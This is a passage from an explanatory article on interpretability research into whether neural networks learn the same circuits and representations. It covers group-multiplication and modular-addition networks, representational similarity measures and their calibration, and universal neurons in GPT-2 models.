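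A representation $\rho$ gives each operation a matrix, in such a way that $\rho(a)\rho(b)=\rho(ab)$. For numbers on a clock face, the matrices are rotations. Every finite group has a limited number of irreducible representations, the basic ones that make up all the others. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. Multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$.
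3. For each possible answer $c$, multiply by $\rho(c^{-1})$, which undoes $c$, and take the trace, the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal.

If $c=ab$, the operations cancel and leave the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For rotations, the trace is $2\cos w(a+b-c)$, twice the clock's logit. The clock is therefore a special case, and its frequencies correspond to irreducible representations.

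In $S_5$, the "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. Its trace is the number of objects that $ab$ and $c$ put in the same place, minus one. The correct answer scores 4, and the closest wrong answers, which put three objects in the right place, score 2. The "sign" representation is a single number, 1 if a rearrangement takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. On its own, it can rule out only half the answers.

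Chughtai and colleagues examined one $S_5$ network closely and found that these two traces explained 85% of the variation in its logits. Removing the remaining variation did not increase the network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. They then trained networks on seven groups, with four seeds and two architectures for each, and found the same algorithm in all 56 networks.

They used these networks to test strong universality, in which every model trained in a similar way forms the same features and circuits, against weak universality, in which models only follow common principles. The results favored weak universality, because the networks shared an algorithm but differed in the representations they used.

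For that second test, Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on $S_5$ with the same design but different seeds. Most used two representations, typically sign and standard, but some used others or more than two. None used the six-dimensional representation. The researchers had expected networks to learn simpler representations more often, but found only a loose tendency. Transformers used fewer representations than the networks without attention, despite having more weights.

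A researcher who had studied one of these networks would therefore know which kinds of circuit to look for in the next, but not which ones it contained. That knowledge is still useful because $S_5$ has only six nontrivial irreducible representations. Chughtai and colleagues thought that real tasks might have a similar "periodic table" of possible features, even if strong universality is false.

The second step was the weakest part of their case. In neurons tied to the standard representation, the matrix product $\rho(ab)$ explained only about 11% of the variation in activity. Removing that 11% ruined the network's performance, so the network did rely on it. But they had explained how neurons could do the multiplication only for one-dimensional representations, where each matrix is a single number.

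### The same kind of network with cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up to train 128 networks on $S_5$ and 100 on rearrangements of six objects. They found that nearly every neuron sorted the rearrangements into cosets, equal-sized blocks that a group divides into. For example, one block contains all the rearrangements that move object 1 to place 5. Apart from the sign representation, they found no stored matrices and no matrix multiplication.

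Suppose a neuron helps to detect whether $ab$ is in that block. It is if $b$ moves object 1 to some place $x$, and $a$ moves whatever is in place $x$ to place 5. The neuron can therefore ignore everything about $b$ except where it moves object 1, and everything about $a$ except which place it empties into place 5. In an idealised neuron, the two inputs contribute these amounts:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
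|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution from $a$ | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Contribution from $b$ | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The contributions cancel only if both inputs point to the same place. But ReLU also turns negative totals into zero, so one neuron cannot distinguish a match from a negative total, and the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pairing of an object with a place, are enough to identify any rearrangement of five objects.

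If this explanation is right, ReLU only hinders the trained network, and replacing it with the absolute value should improve performance because each neuron would then respond to any mismatch. When Stander and colleagues made this change, the average loss fell from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-13}$, an improvement the matrix algorithm does not predict. Reversing the sign of one input's contributions reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100%, as expected from the cancellation.

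The earlier study's evidence from the logits can't distinguish a network that counts blocks from one that multiplies matrices. If a network gives $c$ one point for every block that contains both $c$ and $ab$, its score for $c$ is the number of objects that $c$ and $ab$ put in the same place. That number is the trace of the standard representation plus one, so both networks rank the answers identically.

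The new description also changed which networks counted as alike. Circuits built on one type of ten-element subgroup were concentrated on different irreducible representations in different runs. These count as different circuits under the matrix account, but Stander and colleagues found that they behaved identically. Some of the variety between seeds may therefore have come from how researchers described the networks.

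Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both studies had missed. The matrices of each representation rearrange a small, fixed set of vectors, and each neuron uses a pair of them. For the standard representation of $S_5$, the set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. This account uses both representations and cosets, but the network doesn't need to multiply full matrices.

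Wu and colleagues also judged explanations more strictly, by turning each one into a program that reads a network's weights and calculates a lower bound on its accuracy without trying every input. If the explanation is wrong or too vague, the bound is low. Their own explanation gave a bound of at least 95% for 45% of the $S_5$ networks, and the program ran three times faster than testing every input. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful bound. For the other 55% of networks, either the new explanation leaves something out or the bound is looser than it needs to be.

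### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, used cosets to unify the clock and pizza algorithms. They started from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, under which a number can be identified from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Each list is a coset, and 10 is the only number in both.

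The theorem is no help with addition modulo 59, because 59 is prime and cannot be split into smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduced approximate cosets. Take addition modulo 11 and a neuron with frequency 4. Around its circle, the numbers come in the order 0, 3, 6, 9, 1, 4, 7, 10, 2, 5, 8. If the neuron responds most strongly to 0, it also responds to 3 and 8, more weakly to 5 and 6, and not at all to the rest. The approximate coset is {5, 8, 0, 3, 6}. Neurons with other frequencies pick out other sets, and the network adds up their votes:

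$$h(c)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\cos\frac{2\pi f_\ell(c-a-b)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the modulus and $f_1,\dots,f_m$ are the frequencies. Each frequency contributes its maximum to the correct answer's score. A wrong answer may score high at one frequency but is unlikely to do so at all of them.

They proved how many frequencies are enough if the network picks them at random. With probability at least $\rho$, the correct answer beats every wrong one by more than $\delta m$, provided that

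$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

The number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus $n$. For $\rho=0.9$ and $\delta=0.1$, a modulus of 59 needs five frequencies and a modulus of 590 needs seven.

On this account, the clock and the pizza are two ways of producing the votes. The pizza's extra factor changes the weight of a vote, but not which answer it supports. McCracken and colleagues trained networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. Replacing the neurons with fitted sine waves preserved accuracy over a wide range of training settings. The number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve. For a modulus of 66, which does have factors, networks of every design tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets.

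Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding are an exception, since they learn every possible frequency, about $n/2$ of them. Adding a layer or a trainable embedding reduces the number to a few, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

The link to the Chinese Remainder Theorem is also looser than the name suggests. The number of parts in the theorem depends on how $n$ factorises, but the number of frequencies in their proof depends on how likely a wrong answer is to get enough votes by chance. Their proof that neurons respond to approximate cosets adds little because, as they point out, any sine wave would do the same. Their testable claims are that the neurons follow sine waves and that on the order of $\log n$ frequencies are enough.

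### Whether the clock exists

*On the geometry and topology of representations*, by some of the same researchers, went further and argued that the pure clock does not arise in practice. The team trained 703 networks of each of four designs and studied all the neurons of the same frequency together. Their combined activity across all input pairs should form a circle if the network adds angles, or fill a disc if it averages positions. Transformers with uniform attention and with ordinary attention both gave a disc, as did the network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the clock.

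A third design, which adds the two embeddings before processing them, also gave a disc. The fourth, which joins them end to end, gave a torus (the surface of a doughnut), which represents $a$ and $b$ separately. Flattening the torus in a certain way produces the disc, so the team argues that all four designs use versions of the same shape.

The two kinds of transformer are still not identical. The team compared where their neurons responded most strongly and found a distance of 0.03 between them, compared with 0.17–0.20 between either transformer and the design that gives a torus. But the distance was 0.78 on one of Zhong's original tests, which checks whether small changes to $a$ and to $b$ affect the logits in the same way. Some neurons in the transformers with ordinary attention also contain the angle-sum terms that a clock would produce, so the clock seems to remain as a minor ingredient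 in those networks. The theory assumes that neurons follow sine waves, so it may not cover the networks that arranged their numbers in lines.

### Predicting a network before training it

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a network's final form researchers can predict. They explain why networks trained from different random seeds end up using different frequencies. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all the frequencies. The one that starts strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights grows fastest, until the others hardly matter. The proof is mainly for neurons that square their input, but the experiments used ReLU.

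A neuron's frequency is therefore not arbitrary, but a researcher would need that network's starting weights to predict it. Studying another trained network would not help. The networks in these experiments had no trainable embedding, and their 512 neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies for a modulus of 23. This fits the exception that McCracken and colleagues reported.

Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, predicted from the task alone which subspace a network's embeddings should end up in. The subspace should respect the symmetry of the task, which leaves only combinations of irreducible representations, and it must let the network tell all the operations apart. For $S_5$, the two smallest subspaces that meet both conditions each have 16 of the 120 possible dimensions.

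Jeong and colleagues then trained 20 networks without interfering. All 20 favoured the same candidate subspace, the one behind the coset circuits. At the end of training, the median network had 90.5% of its embedding's squared length in that subspace, compared with 13.3% at random. Eight networks had only 33–57% there, but they also solved the task. When a network was confined to the predicted subspace from the start, it generalised after about 150 training steps instead of 64,050. A random subspace of the same size did not work.

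The same candidate representation won in all 20 networks, which suggests strong universality, while the 50 seeds in the earlier study suggested the opposite. The results probably differ partly because Jeong and colleagues looked for the main representation, while Chughtai and colleagues counted any whose trace had a correlation above 0.005 with the logits. The 20 networks also learned from the same examples, and the theory does not explain why one candidate always won. Starting with just 18% of the embedding in the other candidate's subspace was enough to make that one win in all five runs.

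Jeong and colleagues also predicted how accurate networks would be without a suitable subspace. A network restricted to the sign of each rearrangement can determine only whether the answer is odd or even. That leaves 60 possible answers, so no training can raise its accuracy over all input pairs above 1/60. This limit is a theorem, so the experiments could test only how close networks come to it. Across 157 restricted networks, final accuracy differed from the calculated level by 3% on average. When the researchers removed every representation that can tell all the rearrangements apart, networks trained from ten different seeds each got exactly 149 of the 8,640 test pairs right.

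### Sameness at different levels of description

Most of these disagreements are about how much detail two networks must have in common to count as the same. Four descriptions of a modular-addition network show the range:

| Description | Does it hold across networks? | What it predicts about a new network |
|---|---|---|
| It gives the right sums | Yes, if training succeeded | Its answers, but nothing about its parts |
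| It adds up votes from sine-wave neurons | Yes, in most of the designs tested | Fitted sine waves can replace its neurons, and with a trainable embedding it needs only a few frequencies |
| It averages positions on a circle | Depends on the design | Its scores shrink when $a$ and $b$ are far apart |
| It uses frequencies 3, 17 and 44 | Varies with the seed | Which circles to remove to make it fail |

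One objection to the claim that all these networks use one algorithm is that any two networks will match if researchers describe them abstractly enough. The description in the first row, for example, would be true even of a network that had memorised all 3,481 sums modulo 59.

The second row is more specific, because a network could give the right sums without fitting it. There is no reason for the neurons of a memorising network to follow sine waves, and replacing them with sine waves would probably destroy its accuracy. The same is true of a network that added digits and carried the one, as people do on paper. Researchers could have found networks like these, but found none among those they analysed closely. The objection therefore holds only against a looser description than this one.

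A description can pass this test and still be too abstract for some purposes. Knowing that two networks both add up votes from sine waves, for example, is not enough to predict how each will react to damage. When Zhong and colleagues reduced each network to a single circle, the pizza network failed completely for certain differences between $a$ and $b$, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. Developmental system drift creates the same problem in biology, as with the mating genes of the two yeasts.

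Whether a finding transfers therefore depends on what it is meant to predict. A researcher studying a new modular-addition network can expect sine waves, but should check the network's design before assuming that it averages positions. The researcher also has to measure the frequencies again for each network. Chughtai and colleagues were right that the networks follow common principles and differ in the details, even though later work replaced much of their account of the algorithm.

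These tasks are unusually favourable for finding such principles because mathematicians had already listed the irreducible representations of the groups, so researchers knew every component a network might use before they looked inside one. Jeong and colleagues note that their predictions do not apply to tasks without this algebraic structure, which include most of what a language model does. Arithmetic may be a partial exception, since *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a finding that the language model Llama-3.1-8B uses the same addition mechanism for months, weekdays and hours.

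## Whether whole representations grow alike as models improve

Researchers cannot list the possible parts of a language model or an image network in advance, as they could for modular addition, but they can make a coarser comparison between whole layers. They give two models the same inputs, take a layer from each, and measure how far inputs with similar representations in one layer also have similar representations in the other. If the layers become more alike by this measure as models improve, findings about today's models may be more likely to hold in later ones.

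### Comparing layers whose neurons do not correspond

Since the neurons of separately trained models do not correspond by position, and one layer may have 768 neurons and the other 4,096, similarity measures compare how the two layers arrange the inputs. Suppose model A's layer has one neuron, model B's has two, and both models process four words:

| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | −1 | (−1, −0.9) |
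| Dog | −1 | (−1, 0.9) |
| Car | 1 | (1, −0.9) |
| Truck | 1 | (1, 0.9) |

Model A separates animals from vehicles. Model B does too, but it also separates small things from large ones.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether the two layers have the same overall geometry. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the tables of activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron, after subtracting each neuron's average. Then

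$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the example, $X^\top Y=(4,\,0)$, so the numerator is 16. $X^\top X$ is 4, and $Y^\top Y$ has 4 and 3.24 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which gives $\sqrt{4^2+3.24^2}\approx5.15$. The score is $16/(4\times5.15)\approx0.78$. Renumbering the neurons, rotating the whole arrangement or scaling it up would not change the score.

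Mutual nearest neighbours is a more local measure. For each input $i$, it takes the $k$ closest other inputs in each layer, $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$, and calculates the average share that the two lists have in common:

$$\mathrm{mKNN}_k(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

With $k=1$, the score is 1 because each of the four inputs has the same nearest neighbour in both models. The cat's, for example, is the dog. If 0.9 is changed to 1.1 throughout model B, the dog is 2.2 away from the cat and the car only 2. All four inputs change neighbours and the score drops to 0, while CKA falls only to 0.64. The two measures can therefore differ widely for the same pair of models.

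### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one has been trained only on images and another only on text. They argued that because a photograph and its caption are two views of the same event, a model that gets good enough at either will end up representing the event itself. The name comes from Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

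Huh and colleagues' most striking evidence was that vision and language models represent the distances between inputs more similarly as they get larger. They tested this with 1,024 images and their captions from Wikipedia, giving the images to the vision models and the captions to the language models. The score was the overlap between each item's ten nearest neighbours in the two models, at whichever pair of layers matched best. More capable language models shared more neighbours with the vision models, although nobody had trained most of these pairs to match.

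Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, which narrows the options for general-purpose models. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation available. Training also favours simple solutions, and does so more strongly in larger networks.

### How width and depth inflate similarity

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. One cause is width, the number of neurons in a layer. Measured on $n$ inputs, two unrelated neurons will have a small correlation by chance, and its square averages about $1/(n-1)$. CKA's numerator adds up such squares over every pair of neurons. If both layers have $d$ unrelated neurons of equal variance, there are $d^2$ pairs, and as long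 as $d$ is small compared with $n$, each term in the denominator is about $\sqrt d$. The chance score is then roughly

$$\frac{d^2/(n-1)}{\sqrt d\,\sqrt d}\approx\frac dn.$$

For wider layers the denominator grows too, and with purely random activations the chance score is about $d/(n+d)$. On 1,024 inputs, that is 0.43 for layers of 768 neurons and 0.80 for layers of 4,096. Real layers have lower chance scores because their neurons are correlated, but their scores also tend to rise with width. In the models that Gröger and colleagues compared, $d/n$ ranged from 0.19 to 8.

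Neighbour overlap hardly has this problem. Two unrelated layers share $k/(n-1)$ of their neighbours on average, however wide they are. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is just under 1%.

The other cause is depth. Researchers seldom know which layers should correspond, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 12-layer model gives 288 scores, while comparing it with a 32-layer model gives 768. The highest of 768 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 288. Deeper models are usually wider as well, so both effects raise the scores of large models.

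To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each image is paired with a random one, using the same shuffle for every layer. They search for the best pair of layers again and record its score. After repeating this many times, they take roughly the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores as a threshold $\tau$ and rescale the real score $s$:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

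Suppose a small pair of models scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large pair scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50. The calibrated scores are 0.25 for the small pair and 0.20 for the large pair, so the large pair now scores lower.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same 1,024 items. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another global measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that uses only short distances showed no agreement after calibration, so the models' representations seemed to match in which items are close together but not in how close they are. Tests with video gave the same pattern.

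Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods. This claim is weaker than the Platonic one, since models with the same geometry would also have the same neighbours. The 2024 evidence already relied on neighbours, so the revision takes away less of it than the new name suggests. Huh and colleagues had reported only "a very weak trend of alignment" with CKA, as Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*.

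Bangachev and colleagues suggest why models might agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. In their account, each input has a few attributes, and a model represents it as a weighted sum of one direction per attribute. Two photographs of brown dogs share several attributes, so they will be close together in any good model. How close depends on how much weight each model gives to colour or breed, which varies between models. They also think that width contributes to real similarity, because a wider layer has room for directions that interfere less with one another, which should make the shared attributes easier to detect.

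### Replies to the correction

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected that CKA and neighbour overlap differ in two ways at once. CKA is global and depends on distances, while neighbour overlap is local and ignores them. To separate the two differences, they built a global measure that ignores distances. It links all of a model's inputs into a minimum spanning tree, the connected network with the shortest total length, and counts the links that two models share. This overlap also grew with capability after calibration. When they gave credit for shared links and neighbours only if the distances were similar too, agreement fell about equally for both measures. With a tolerance under which a 10% difference in distance removes about 60% of the credit, 39% of the local agreement and 35% of the global agreement remained.

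The new measure partly depends on neighbour overlap, because a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these links made up about 88% of the tree links that vision and language models shared. The tree result therefore mostly repeats the finding about neighbours and adds little evidence that the models agree on a larger scale.

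Shi and colleagues' own objection is more serious, because it concerns the calibration. Different layers have different chance scores under CKA. Suppose a model's best match is at layer 20, which scores 0.60 where chance would give 0.30. Suppose also that chance alone gives 0.50 at layer 5. Shuffling and then searching for the best layer will usually pick layer 5, so the calibration compares 0.60 with 0.50, and layer 20's margin over chance shrinks from 0.30 to 0.10. If the highest chance score grows faster with model size than the highest real score, calibration can turn a rising trend into a falling one.

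They checked this in four families of language models, measuring the trend as the rank correlation between model size and CKA with vision models:

| Family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right. Gröger and colleagues showed that the raw CKA trend was poor evidence for global convergence, but the trend's disappearance is not a good reason to reject the idea.

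The fixed-layer results are fragile too. Two of the families had only three sizes, too few for a reliable trend. The results also depend heavily on how researchers prepare the activations, usually by trimming extreme values and then scaling each vector to the same length. When Shi and colleagues skipped the trimming, the middle-layer trend in BLOOMZ reversed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. Even the finding that survived calibration can therefore depend on a routine step like trimming.

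The number of inputs also matters. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that neighbour overlap between vision and language models drops sharply on larger collections if $k$ stays fixed. Shi and colleagues measured a median overlap of 9.1% on 256 images and 0.85% on 16,384. Some of this fall is expected because the test is stricter on a larger collection, where the ten nearest images are much closer together. Chance overlap also falls, from about 3.9% to 0.06%, so the models were further above chance on the larger collection. But copies of one language model trained from different seeds kept almost the same overlap at every size. Vision and language models seem to agree that a photograph of a dog belongs with other dogs, but they agree much less about which dog photographs are most similar to it.

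*Back into Plato's Cave* also found that the trend levels off for recent language models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that it continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough. A poor caption omits much of what is in the picture, and *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) shows that correcting for such noise changes which models look most alike. Even with better captions, Herbst and colleagues found much less agreement between vision and language models than between two models of the same kind.

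### Untrained models that agree

Shuffling can show whether two models' representations are more similar than expected by chance, but not whether training made them similar. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average CKA was 0.612 between two trained models and 0.864 between two untrained models with random weights.

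They did not calibrate these scores, and with only 800 inputs CKA would be inflated. But width cannot be the whole explanation, because neighbour overlap, which would be below 0.01 by chance, was also higher for the untrained models (0.592 against 0.435). A more likely reason is that an untrained transformer still passes on much of its input, so two questions that share most of their words will probably produce similar activations whatever the weights are. Shuffling the questions would destroy this agreement, so it would still count as real after calibration.

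Usama and Chang conclude that transformers start out alike because they share a design, and that training makes them less alike. The scores show that a shared design can produce a great deal of agreement before any learning, but it is less clear that training only makes models diverge. In the same study, trained models scored 0.875 in their earlier layers and 0.274 in their later ones, so their overall score of 0.612 may largely reflect a mixture of layers that agree and layers that do not.

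Training may also change what networks have in common. Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, broke the activity of many image networks into separate dimensions and tested how well other networks could predict each one. Most dimensions were specific to one network, but a small share appeared in all of them, even when the networks had different designs or tasks. Untrained networks had common dimensions too, but these matched brain scans of people looking at the same pictures far less well than the common dimensions of trained networks did. Training had therefore given the networks something in common that their design alone did not.

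An untrained network of the same design is a useful second baseline, especially when comparing two language models. It probably matters less when comparing a vision model with a language model. Pixels and words have little surface similarity for random weights to preserve, so agreement between these models is better evidence of learning, even though the scores are lower.

### Three explanations of agreement

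According to the Platonic hypothesis, models agree because there is one best way to represent the world and better models come closer to it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that it is unclear what they would be converging to. Huh and colleagues describe the target as a probability distribution over events in the world, but such a distribution is not itself a representation. Knowledge of the distribution would be a representation, but the same knowledge might be stored in many ways.

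Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, think that models form similar representations because they develop under similar constraints, including their design, training data and goals. An animal's *Umwelt* is the part of the world it can sense and act on. Bees see ultraviolet but not red, for example, and a bigger brain would not give a bee human representations. Today's vision models learn from photographs that people took, often sorted into categories that people named, and language models learn from what people wrote. On this view, the models form similar representations because they all share a human *Umwelt*.

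Under the hypothesis that there is one best representation, whatever a model does not share with others should be mostly error. Bosch and colleagues instead expect many differences between models to be systematic and useful, as they are between species.

A third idea, contravariance, is that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two networks that succeed are more likely to be alike. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a version of this for networks with few or no spare neurons. A neuron that outputs zero when its total input is negative puts a bend in the network's response where it switches on. A linear map can stretch or rotate a space, but it cannot remove a bend. If two networks match up to a linear map in two adjacent layers, their bends must therefore match, and so must the individual neurons that the task uses. For example, if the task needs at least 60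 of the 100 neurons in a layer, at least 60 must have a counterpart in the other network. Yamins and Nayebi also show that, under similar conditions, a match in the last layer implies matches in the earlier layers.

The small networks that solved one group-theory task with different representations fit this idea, since the task was easy and allowed several solutions. But we can conclude little from the theorem about networks with plenty of spare neurons, which probably include most language models.

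Contravariance is compatible with either of the other explanations, and one of Huh and colleagues' three reasons is a form of it. It implies that networks trained on the same hard task will be alike, but leaves open whether networks with different tasks will be. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to vary the difficulty of the task and the overlap in constraints independently:

| Explanation | Models with very different data, senses and goals all improve | The task gets harder and nothing else changes |
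|---|---|---|
| One best model of the world | They become more alike | Models become more alike |
| Overlapping constraints | They stay in separate clusters, with the same differences in every seed | No general prediction |
| Fewer solutions to hard tasks | No prediction unless they share a task | Models become more alike, especially if they have few spare neurons |

The middle column is the more informative test of the Platonic hypothesis. Researchers could train increasingly capable models on bat echolocation and on ordinary photographs, and see whether their representations become more alike or form separate clusters. Existing comparisons can't settle this because, as Bosch and colleagues point out, they have mostly used similar, human-centred models. The lasting gap between vision and language models may be evidence of separate clusters, but it may also reflect the different information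 in an image and its caption, which Huh and colleagues had allowed would limit agreement.

Usama and Chang's data are a weak test of contravariance. Models were more alike on questions most of them got wrong (0.897) than on questions most got right (0.830), except in mathematics, where the pattern reversed. But contravariance concerns the difficulty of the task a network is trained on, and a hard question that models fail does not narrow down the ways of succeeding.

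### Similar layers and different mechanisms

Two layers that score highly may still use what they represent in different ways. Usama and Chang trained a simple classifier to predict from one model's activations whether the model would answer correctly, and then applied it to other models. It was right 66% of the time, against 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the relevant directions from the activations, only 1.5% of answers changed, or 5.5% in a larger set of questions. They conclude that models share this information without using it. But the classifier's lead was only three percentage points, so it may also have found little worth removing. Either way, finding the same information in two models did not reveal a shared mechanism.

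A low score is no better evidence that two mechanisms differ. Shi and colleagues note that a network can stretch or rotate a representation and compensate in the weights applied to it, leaving every output the same. In the four-word example, model B could raise 0.9 to 1.1 and reduce the next layer's weights to match. Its answers would stay the same, but its neighbour overlap with model A would fall from 1 to 0.

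Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make a related argument from the philosophy of mind. A state that tends to occur when a dog is present also tends to occur with certain patterns of light, and sometimes with a badly lit horse. Correlation alone cannot show which of these the state represents. Researchers also need to know how later parts of the system use it, which requires tracing and altering the mechanism.

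Usama and Chang suggest that findings about how models process their input, such as those about induction heads, should carry over between designs, because earlier layers had a similarity score of 0.875. But their untrained models scored 0.864 without having learned any induction heads. Two models could reach such a score whether or not they both have induction heads, so researchers have to look for the heads in each model and test what happens when they disable them.

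## Matching single neurons and features across models

To apply a finding about one neuron or feature to another model, a researcher has to find its counterpart there, much as a biologist has to find a gene's ortholog in another species. A similarity score for a whole layer does not show which parts of the two models correspond. A search for the best match always returns one, even if the other model has no real counterpart, so the researcher also needs a rule for deciding when a match is good enough.

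### Neurons that recur across seeds

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for such counterparts in a replication of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They used five copies of the small version and five of the medium version, with only the random seed differing between copies of the same size. This was meant to be the most favourable test, because any larger change, such as a new design, should make matches rarer.

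They ran the models on 100 million tokens of text and recorded how active every neuron was at each token. For each neuron in the first copy, they then did the following:

1. Find the neuron in a second copy, in any layer, whose activity has the highest correlation with it.
2. Replace the second copy's neurons with random mixtures of the neurons in each layer, and find the best correlation again.
3. Subtract the second correlation from the first.
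4. Repeat this for the other three copies and average the four differences.

In symbols, the result for neuron $i$ is

$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m}-\max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\right),$$

where $\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ is its correlation with neuron $j$ of copy $m$, and $\bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ its correlation with mixture $j$. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if $\varrho_i$ is above 0.5. A neuron whose best matches average 0.80, against 0.25 for the mixtures, would just qualify. The subtraction corrects for chance matches, which are bound to occur among nearly 100,000 candidates.

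In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified as universal, or just over 1%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons may become rarer in larger models, but Pythia-160M is about as large as GPT-2 small, so size alone does not explain the gap between those two.

The few universal neurons are mostly easy to interpret. They are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as we would expect of a neuron that detects one specific thing. The most common kind responds to a single token, which is a word or piece of a word. Eighteen of the 26 letters have a neuron that responds to the letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Other neurons respond to places in Canada, or fire when the previous token contains a comma.

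Gurnee and colleagues also used the weights to infer how neurons affect the model's output. In the second half of GPT-2 medium, neurons that raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, become increasingly common in later layers. Near the end, neurons that lower the probability of such sets become much more common. All five seeds followed this pattern, and five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters largely did too. So a researcher who has studied one model can predict what kinds of neuron the next will contain and roughly where, even though few individual neurons have a close counterpart.

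To find out when these neurons appear, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, examined five copies of GPT-2 small a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.74% to 5.56% and then 5.71%. Most universal neurons had therefore formed before the first measurement, but the study does not show exactly when. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and more than 90% in the last two layers. The share of universal neurons depends heavily on the cut-off for counting a neuron as universal, though. At the last checkpoint it was 11.33% with a cut-off of 0.4 and 2.41% with 0.6.

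Nandan and colleagues also set the outputs of universal neurons to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The predictions changed much more than when they zeroed non-universal neurons, and universal neurons in the first layer had by far the largest effect. The size of this contrast is hard to judge because they describe the comparison group both as a control group and as all the non-universal neurons. Zeroing all the non-universal neurons would remove about 94% of the neurons, which ought to ruin the model, yet the reported change was minimal, so the comparison group was probably much smaller.

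### Why features can agree when neurons do not

Suppose two models both represent whether a text is in French and whether it is about law, and these properties vary independently and by the same amount. Model A has one neuron for each property, while model B has one neuron for their sum and another for their difference. Each of B's neurons has a correlation of 0.71 with A's French neuron. If B instead mixed 16 such properties equally over 16 neurons, the correlation would fall to 0.25, and no neuron in B would count as a match. A researcher could still recover the French property exactly by adding and subtracting B's neurons in the right combination.

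Real neurons cannot mix properties quite so freely, because they pass on almost nothing when their total input is negative. But superposition has a similar mixing effect, because features share neurons. The fraction of features that are universal can therefore be larger than the fraction of neurons that are. Most researchers use sparse autoencoders to find the features.

### Whether a sparse autoencoder gives the same answer twice

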